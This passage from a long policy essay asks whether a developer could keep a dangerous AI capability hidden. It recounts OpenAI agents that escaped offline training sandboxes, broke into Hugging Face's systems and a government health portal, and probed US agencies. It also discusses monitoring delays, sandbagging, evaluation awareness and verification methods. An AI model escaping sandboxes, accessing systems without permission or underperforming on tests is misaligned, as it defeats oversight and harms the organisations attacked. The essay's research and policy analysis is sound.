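Important details took longer to come out. On 24 July Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Readers could work it out roughly, because Hugging Face had written on Thursday 16 July that the intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend. By 29 July much more information was public, including a 23-page report from Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). On 18 August Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the public still did not know exactly what OpenAI had asked its models to do.

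The technical report, published later, revealed that an OpenAI team had seen agents use the internet without permission about eight weeks before the company told the public that its models had escaped. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but writes that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages in early July. The delay therefore looks more like a failure to understand what was happening than a decision to hide it.

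Reporting laws might not have made much difference. If the discovery of 27 June had counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it by 12 July, in the middle of the break-in. But nobody had been hurt, and the agents were taking a test meant to measure their hacking, so OpenAI could have argued that the discovery did not count. Even if OpenAI had filed one, a confidential report to California would not have warned Hugging Face.

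The break-in also revealed the prototype itself. OpenAI had never planned to release it, so no launch would have led journalists or outside testers to ask questions. Agents running on it gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June, 25 days before the public learned that the model existed. By both companies' accounts, their own security teams discovered what it had done, without help from a journal, an evaluator or a regulator. Hugging Face's role was similar to that of the engineers who drove the Volkswagens, except that it had not chosen to run a test.

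### Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI was quicker to warn people about Astra, a model it did intend to sell. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Axios reported the news the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

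The rating was still provisional on 18 August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Forlini's article that day presented the rating as settled. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the rating was settled by 1 September.

Network owners who followed the news therefore had 25 days' warning before OpenAI was sure. They knew roughly what kind of attack to expect, but not which systems Astra could break into. OpenAI's statement relied on preliminary tests that it must have run before 7 August, but network owners could not tell how long before that date it had suspected the danger.

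OpenAI's announcement about Astra is evidence that a developer may disclose a dangerous capability before it has to. But OpenAI's framework required stricter safeguards for a model rated Critical, and the company would have had to explain to waiting customers why Astra was late. No customers are waiting for a prototype, so a developer would not have to explain its delay. *Path to Astra* calls Astra the first model OpenAI has designated Critical, so the prototype that broke into Hugging Face had not received that rating. Perhaps it fell short of the definition, or nobody had rated it.

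The 18 August post also revealed that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause began in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), so at least 18 days passed before the public learned of it.

### The September pause

On 20 September, another OpenAI model got onto the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. It exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It sent at least 20 questions to a public chatbot, including one about the capital of France, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

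OpenAI stopped that training run the same day and later extended the pause to most work on its most capable models. It explained both decisions in a report on the incident, published on Friday 25 September and quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*. Kahn (2026) covered the pause the next day in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

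The public knew about OpenAI's pause within five days, so the case is not evidence of concealment. The Hong Kong site unwire.hk wrongly reported that OpenAI first disclosed the pause on 18 November, 59 days after it began. The mistake may come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's use of AI agents that appeared that day. On 25 September outsiders could know how the model had escaped and what OpenAI had stopped, but not when training would resume. Training reportedly resumed on 1 October.

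Outsiders could also learn how well OpenAI's new monitoring had worked. An alert went off about 15 minutes after the model reached the chatbot, and a staff member began investigating three minutes later. But the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI also found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by the same route, and its monitoring had rated some of them as less serious than they were.

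In one case, the Australian government learned of an AI agent's intrusion 84 days after it happened. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a government health-services portal and opened both public and private files. Australian officials said that it had not accessed anyone's personal data. OpenAI found the incident on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, and told the government 30 days later, on 10 September.

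Other cases came out in the same week as the September pause. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. At the Department of Education, for example, they had found keys to government data, though they collected only public information. According to the Los Angeles Times article, Transluce separately reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into one of the department's websites. OpenAI had not confirmed this. If Transluce was right, an evaluator had found something the company had not disclosed.

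OpenAI may have had good reasons to take 30 days over the Australian case, since it had to review a huge number of old records and notify dozens of organisations. But it told Hugging Face about its models' involvement on the day it found the link. Hugging Face had already noticed the attack and was looking for the culprit, while the Australian government had apparently noticed nothing. Developer A's model has not attacked anyone yet, so nobody outside the company is looking for it.

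## What chips, electricity and published results give away

Nobody outside Developer A is looking for its model, but an investigator could study the company's buildings, job advertisements and loans without its permission. Such traces are good evidence that a project exists and fair evidence of its size. Most of them reveal almost nothing about what a model can do, although the second half of the fourth premise is that they would reveal a hidden capability.

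### What each trace reveals

| Trace | Does it reveal a project? | Its scale? | Its capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Yes, if records name the real buyer | Roughly | No |
| Electricity use | Sometimes | Yes, for a whole site | No |
| Buildings | Yes, if they are large | Roughly | No |
| Hiring | Yes | Weakly | At most a hint |
| Spending | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unusual results | Yes | No | Yes, for the ability on show |

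Frontier AI currently leaves large physical traces. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and a developer that buys tens of thousands of them also needs a building, a cooling system and a connection to the power grid. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that countries can probably see each other's AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

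Most of these traces reveal little new about a well-known company. It is already publicly known that OpenAI and Anthropic train models, so a satellite photograph of another data centre adds little. Such traces are useful for detecting a whole project that a government is hiding, but Developer A is hiding only what one of its models can do.

A company can also use the same chips to serve customers, run experiments or train a new model, and an outsider who measured the building's electricity use would struggle to tell which. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, 64% goes to research on new capabilities and 19% to customers. Such figures would show how hard a company was working on its next model, but not what the model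 had learned.

Hiring is ambiguous for a different reason. If Developer A advertised for experts in breaking into networks, it might be training a model to hack, but it would also need these experts to protect its own systems and test its models for dangerous abilities.

Financial documents can reveal a company's decisions as well as its finances. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale, filed on 26 October 2026, mentioned that the company had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to improve its security. Amodei's essay of 30 November made the delay widely known. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the actual one. But the blogger believes there was a delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Investors were told about the delay because it could cost them money,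 so a prospectus is unlikely to include a warning that matters mainly to others, such as hospitals.

### Computing power as a guide to capability

The American and European laws base their thresholds on the computing power used in training, which now looks like an even rougher guide to danger than lawmakers assumed. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to similar figures from OpenAI. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outside estimates had typically been too high.

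Most of the year's Claude models would therefore fall below California's threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and that relying on it had already left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information was a competitive disadvantage, which is why developers usually keep it secret.

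Even careful outsiders can misjudge how much computation a model's training took. In replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov said he had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the original training of the Claude Opus 4 models, which would have required the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the disclosure, he thought 25,000 chips more likely. He also noted that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations.

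Computing power is also a poor guide because post-training can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw model predicts text (lower is better). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) includes Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
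| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but it scored 12 points below o3. Radar Digital notes that the models were tested with different settings, so small differences may mean little. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to attribute to settings. An investigator who learned exactly how good Developer A's model was after pretraining still could not tell which kind of model it had become.

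### How the footprint shrinks

As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability first takes C₀ operations, then t years later it takes:

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

Suppose the first model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train. The table shows what somebody would need to train an equally capable model in 90 days. The figures are for chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, and need 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

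| Time since the first model | Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^25 | 13,000 | 18 megawatts |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 0.2 megawatts |

The first project to build this capability would use as much electricity as about 37,000 American homes, but a project building it three years later would use only as much as about 170 homes. Lowering a legal threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic recommends, would keep such projects above the threshold for only about 15 months longer.

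The figures in the lower rows are probably too small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient. Someone reproducing an old capability on a few hundred chips would therefore get only part of the benefit.

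The leading developers' use of chips and electricity doesn't shrink like this, because they use what they save to build stronger models. The first company to reach a capability is therefore easier to detect than those that repeat it years later. This does little to help outsiders detect Developer A's capability, since its large data centre never looked suspicious.

These numbers give people who want international limits on AI reason to worry. The user backslashN argued that Anthropic's disclosure was very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that a model as good as the first Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods. If he is right, anyone trying to build one in secret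 today would be at the top of the table and would have to hide tens of thousands of chips.

### Searching for a covert project

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) contains the most detailed list of ways to search for hidden AI research. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines an international agreement that bans research likely to advance frontier AI. He describes 28 mechanisms, in four groups, that governments could use to check that others were obeying it.

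| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants |
| Organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Protecting weights and algorithms from theft |

The eight mechanisms for detecting covert projects depend mainly on people. Besides those in the table, they include lie detectors, sting operations and orders from national leaders to report violations. Intelligence agencies could also look for chip rentals or unusual hiring, but Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes. Data centres and chips are AI research's only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips.

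He lists whistleblowers first and expects them and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find a covert project. The search for physical traces therefore still relies on insiders being willing to talk. His model for rewarding whistleblowers is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme, which offers them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

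Scher thinks the hardest problem is a secret data centre. He cites an earlier analysis of the technical advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

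Several of the other mechanisms are weak as well:

- Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening staff.
- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can visit any site in a member country at short notice, but no country has ever used this right.
- Outside tests could detect an unexplained jump in a model's ability, but only if somebody gives the testers the model.

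Automating AI research could make a covert project even harder to find. As long as the research needs rare human experts, investigators can watch and interview them. Scher thinks these experts probably number in the tens of thousands at most. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project needs only chips and has far fewer people who might talk.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, so inspectors could record each one at the factory and later check that it was still where its owner said it was. Looking for large buildings is less reliable because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so even 5,000 chips in one place might be part of a much larger training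 run.

They also estimate how soon various methods could be ready:

- **Physical inspections** could begin immediately, if countries let inspectors in to count chips and install cameras.
- **Secure processors** attached to existing chips could record what the chips do. One version might take less than two years to design and test.
- **Chips that report their own location** would need better protection against tampering, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position.
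- **Identifying training runs from power use** would probably be difficult against a determined cheat, though it might work if inspectors could briefly see the code.

Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart survey would take years of research. They also stress that monitoring a model in use works only if inspectors know about every copy that is running. That is hard even for a public model, and the developer of an internal model can choose not to tell inspectors it exists.

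Both works assume that governments have agreed to be inspected. No such agreement exists, and Developer A may not have broken any law, so an investigator suspicious of its data centre would have no right to enter.

### Famous proofs as evidence of hidden models

Results are the only trace in the first table that directly reveals an ability. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. In September OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog. After each announcement, outsiders knew that the company had a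 model not available to them.

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked it on his own computer and had seen at least three other successful checks, according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. The checkers didn't need access to Claude or have to trust Anthropic. An employee who leaked Developer A's test results would have much weaker evidence to offer.

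The proof is weaker evidence about which model Alpöge used. Business Today described it as an unreleased research version of Claude, but his announcement did not name the version, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Outsiders could reasonably infer that it was unreleased, because no customer had managed anything similar with the public models. They did not have to infer this for the August result, because Anthropic announced that the model was unreleased.

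Someone who runs a hospital network could also reasonably suspect that a model capable of helping with a proof like this could hack well. The Lean code fills about 175,000 files, and a model that can help produce it must be good at programming and at long chains of reasoning. Hacking skill seems to grow out of such general abilities.

But the proof does not show how well the model can hack, because a model can be strong in general and weak at hacking, as Kimi K3 was. The proof also leaves out how many attempts failed and how much computing power they took. Human help makes the model even harder to judge. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A network owner would want to know whether the model could plan an attack without an expert to guide it.

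Results also become public only if somebody wants them to. Alpöge messaged Amodei on a Sunday night to ask about publishing, and the proof was online that Friday. He wrote that he "could not live if I waited even longer". A mathematician who has proved a famous theorem wants people to know, but Developer A's staff would get no such recognition for showing that they could break into a bank.

Public models can also give a false impression of how fast AI is improving. METR investigated progress at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The acceleration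 becomes clear only when internal models are included.

In hacking, the closest equivalent to a surprising proof is a surprising break-in. It can reveal a great deal about what a model can do, but only after someone has been attacked.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a hard test for the idea that a large project cannot hide its traces. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and producing such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products but whose secret purpose was to develop weapons from diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy head, later put its staff at more than 30,000.

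A programme this large left a lot of visible evidence. In the 1970s, American analysts studied satellite photographs of suspicious sites, but factories that make vaccines and factories that make weapons can use the same fermenters, freeze-dryers and sealed laboratories. Photographs are more decisive when the equipment has only one plausible use, as with the Soviet missiles that American spy planes found in Cuba in 1962.

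In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory belonged to the defence ministry, which ran its own part of the biological weapons programme alongside Biopreparat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. The deaths did not settle what the laboratory was doing, and the argument continued until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

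Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme much larger and more advanced than British and American officials had imagined. By then, Biopreparat had existed for about fifteen years. Britain and the United States at first raised his account privately with Soviet leaders, so the public learned of it later. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and told officials more.

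Unlike Developer A, Biopreparat had the advantage of operating in a closed country with a powerful secret police, where journalists could not look up building permits and staff could not leave for a competitor. But its scientists needed laboratories, animals and dangerous microbes, which inspectors could recognise if they got into the right room. When British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that looked designed for testing weapons, though their hosts still denied everything. Inspectors at Developer A would see rows of ordinary computers whether or not a model on them could break into a power grid.

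## Capabilities that nobody has noticed

An AI developer can train a model, use it every day and sell it without discovering everything it can do. A visitor to Developer A could not tell what its model can do by looking at the computers it runs on, and the company's own staff might not know either. The fifth premise of the no-suppression argument, that somebody knows the capability exists, may therefore be false. The argument needs this premise because nobody can leak or announce an ability they don't know about.

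### Why a developer may not know

Training can give a model abilities that nobody planned, so the developer has to test it to learn what it can do. But nobody can test more than a small fraction of the possible tasks. Even AISI's suite of short hacking tasks covers only some of the skills that matter in a real attack.

The result of a test also depends on how the tester runs it. Researchers call getting a model to show its best performance "elicitation". A tester can reword the prompt, give the model tools such as a web browser, train it a little more, or let it use more computing power on each attempt. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR that, on some tasks where a model has to act independently, these choices affected the results much more than the model version did. A model that fails a test under one set of conditions might therefore pass it under another.

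### What better elicitation has revealed

An early attempt to measure such gains came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with C operations does as well with a new technique as a model trained with C′ operations does without it. The gain is then:

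C′ / C

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviewed techniques for improving models that have already been trained. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the computing power in training would have, and for some the figure was more than 20. In one example, researchers taught a small model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computing power. Asking a model to think step by step was equivalent to more than 9 times the training computing power on many tests. It required no further training, though each answer took about ten times as much computing.

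The techniques that did require further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. By one estimate, training GPT-4 used about $50 million of computing, so applying such a technique to it would typically cost less than $500,000. Many more people can afford this than can afford to train a frontier model, so the developer may not be the first to find out what its model can do.

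Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in each individual estimate. Some of the techniques also arguably add an ability instead of revealing one. For example, a model that has never used a calculator has to learn how. But this matters little to a potential victim, such as a hospital, if a criminal can add the ability for a small fraction of the cost of training the model.

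The best recent measurements concern computing power. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that models could use on each task. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million.

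The best models could complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. AISI estimated that this length doubles every 4.7 months, using tests with the smaller budget. At that rate, a tester who kept to the smaller budget would wait about 13 months to see a model complete 14-hour tasks, although existing models could already do so with the larger one. If Developer A had tested its model only with a small token budget, its sixty employees might not have known about the capability.

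The problem may be getting worse. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually made better use of large compute budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate their abilities by more. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, and a determined user might get more out of the same models. In the hacking tests, they told each model when it had succeeded, which made the tests easier, but a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

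The right instructions can also reveal a capability. OpenAI published the prompt behind one of its mathematical proofs, which told the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents. One expert told Scientific American that most of the prompt was there to get the model "to actually put in the effort" (*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*). By contrast, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that asking for shorter answers revealed what large models could do on 7.7% of benchmark problems, which standard prompts had hidden.

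Some low scores reflect a real limit on what a model can do. AISI found that extra computing power stopped improving results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, within the usual budget. Extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes a puzzle in which models had to plan several steps ahead without writing anything down. Further training raised the number of steps they could plan from three to only four or five, and showing the models a few examples gave a good estimate of that limit. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated upper limits on models' test scores. These limits mostly held for later models too, with notable exceptions on a set of hard mathematics problems.

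Tests can also make a model look better than it is. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that any task precise enough to be a benchmark is also precise enough to train for. But low scores on hacking tests are among the least reliable, because a model can check whether an attack works and try again.

### Untested abilities

A developer can miss an ability because nobody tested for it, because the test was poor, or because the model performed below its ability. An episode in mathematics from May 2026 seems to be an example of the first.

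About 80 years ago, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. He thought a method based on a square grid was essentially the best. OpenAI announced in *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* that an internal model had found a better one. The mathematician Xiao Ma then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could already buy, to produce the same result.

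In *But Dumbo could already fly?*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, responded to Ma's result by saying that the newer model makes such discoveries easier. But Hoel read the transcript and found that Ma had given the model few hints. Ma had told it that a disproof was known, asked for a few profound ideas and had it develop one of them. Hoel concludes that developers should check whether their older models can repeat each new discovery.

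Hoel probably underrates the first hint. Someone who knows that a conjecture is false doesn't waste time trying to prove it, and Erdős's authority may have led many people to try. Still, a public model could do something remarkable with a little help, and apparently nobody knew until an internal model had done it first. Hoel's proposed check would be even more useful for hacking capabilities. If a developer announces that its new model can break into power grids, grid operators need to know whether last year's models can too.

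### Bad tests

A model may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so a failure is not always reassuring. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. A newer version later completed the attack.

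Problems with a product and its tools can also keep people from noticing what a model can do. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 for scientific research. The teams reported significant problems that came from the product and its tools, and not necessarily from the model.

Pass-or-fail scoring can hide progress too. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* explains that an ability can improve steadily while the score stays flat and then suddenly jumps. If AISI counted only completed attacks on The Last Ones, a model that reached step 31 of 32 would get the same score as one that could not start. AISI avoids this by also counting the steps a model completes.

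### Performance below ability

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models could sometimes sandbag when researchers prompted them to, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). AISI had no evidence at the time that models did so spontaneously. It published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting sandbagging the same month as the report.

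The worry has grown because models now often suspect that they are being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains that a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, and might underperform. AISI published new findings from its pre-release tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

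A model can suspect that it is being tested and still do its best, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that the model underperformed in 96% of runs. Anthropic's own measure is more relevant, because it is meant to count cases in which awareness of a test affected what the model did. By that measure, Mythos 5.2 showed such awareness in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company said little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The audit also looked at behaviour in general, so an effect there doesn't necessarily mean a lower score on a test of hacking.

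There are similar doubts about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and scored slightly lower on some biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz wonders whether the model was deliberately underperforming, though he says this is mostly because he worries about sandbagging in general. A small drop could easily have another cause, since AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

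Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It lists as limitations of its analysis that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes and might recognise tests more often. This seems about right. There is no good evidence that a frontier model has hidden a major ability by underperforming, but the tests that would normally settle the question become less reliable if models can recognise them.

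### Whether many developers help

The more people try a model, the more of its abilities they will usually find. Anyone who buys access to a public model can discover an ability that the developer missed, as Ma did. An internal model has far fewer users, and most of them are busy with their ordinary work.

Using a variety of models also helps. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compared 21 models on 16 benchmarks. Choosing the best model for each question would have produced 54% fewer errors than using the single best model throughout, and choosing among several attempts as well would have produced 82% fewer. Achieving these reductions would require always knowing which answer to choose, which is unrealistic for many questions but less so for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked.

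However, many developers can also share a blind spot. Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability, and that five developers or institutes each run a test that has a 0.3 probability of missing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is:

0.3^5 ≈ 0.24%

If the tests are perfectly correlated, they all succeed or fail together, so the chance that all five miss the ability is 30%. For partial correlation, suppose that the tests succeed or fail together with probability c and are otherwise independent. The correlation between any two tests is then c, and the chance that all five miss is c × 0.3 + (1 − c) × 0.3^5.

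| Correlation between tests | Chance that all five miss the ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 30% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between tests makes it 13 times as likely that all of them will miss the ability. Five more tests of the same kind would reduce the 3.2% chance of this only to 3.0%. One independent test would reduce it to about 1%, even if that test was just as likely as the others to miss the ability. Someone who wants to find unnoticed capabilities should therefore look for a tester who works differently.

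Developers may all miss the same capability for several reasons. They report results on many of the same benchmarks, so they may all overlook an ability that those benchmarks don't test. They train their models in similar ways, and some train on the output of a rival's model. They also use models to help build tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the software for their own evaluations. If two companies' models tend to make the same mistakes, the companies' tests may have the same gaps.

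Some evidence suggests that models make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors grow more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their accuracy. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos 5.2 found. In HoF-Bench, all ten models missed the same 11 flaws.

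Other figures are less alarming than they sound. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests that similar training data and methods might explain them. But forecasters can make correlated errors without sharing any bias. If three people gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated, because each would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much excess agreement researchers find depends on how they assume independent models would behave. None of these studies measured how often different developers' tests miss the same dangerous ability, so nobody knows which row of the table is most accurate.

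If several companies' models have the same unnoticed ability, the first person to find it in one of them can prompt everyone to check the others. This advantage of similar models is lost if that person is a criminal who tells nobody.

### Whether "concealed" is the right word

An ability that nobody at a company knows about is better described as "unnoticed" than "concealed". Nobody can plan to use an ability they don't know about, so a hospital has less to fear from it than from a secret like Developer A's. But a customer may discover the ability by chance, or an AI agent may use it during a task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

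A developer can fail to notice a problem at first and conceal it later. OpenAI had records of its agent's intrusion into the Australian health-services portal for 54 days before it noticed them, so it was not concealing anything during that time. It then took 30 days to tell the Australian government, and only that delay could count as concealment.

A company that suspects an ability and decides not to test for it is harder to excuse. It can hide its reasons for suspicion, which others might act on, even though it has no test result to hide. A company also conceals something if it finds that its model hacks much better with more computing power but publishes only the score from a test that used little. AISI recommends reporting how performance changes with computing power, which would let readers see whether the score was still rising when the test ended.

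If a model deliberately underperformed, one could say that it was concealing its ability. But no employee would have a secret to leak, so the no-suppression argument could not rest on whistleblowing in this case.

A law that punishes companies only for hiding what they know gives them a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers could instead require particular tests, with a minimum budget for each. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which a developer introduces safeguards before its model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. With a large enough buffer, the safeguards would already be in place if someone later discovered that the model could do more than its tests had shown.

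## When a secret lasts long enough to matter

The sixth premise of the no-suppression argument is that a leak, an announcement or an outside test helps potential victims only if it comes before the damage. Testing this premise means combining the others. Each way a secret can come out has its own rate, and together the rates roughly indicate how long the secret will last.

### Adding up the ways a secret can end

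The exposure rate, r, is the expected number of events per year that would make a secret public. If the events happen independently and at steady rates, r is the sum of the rates for leaks, rivals who find the capability and announce it, traces, and inspections. The chance that the secret survives for t years is then:

exp(−rt)

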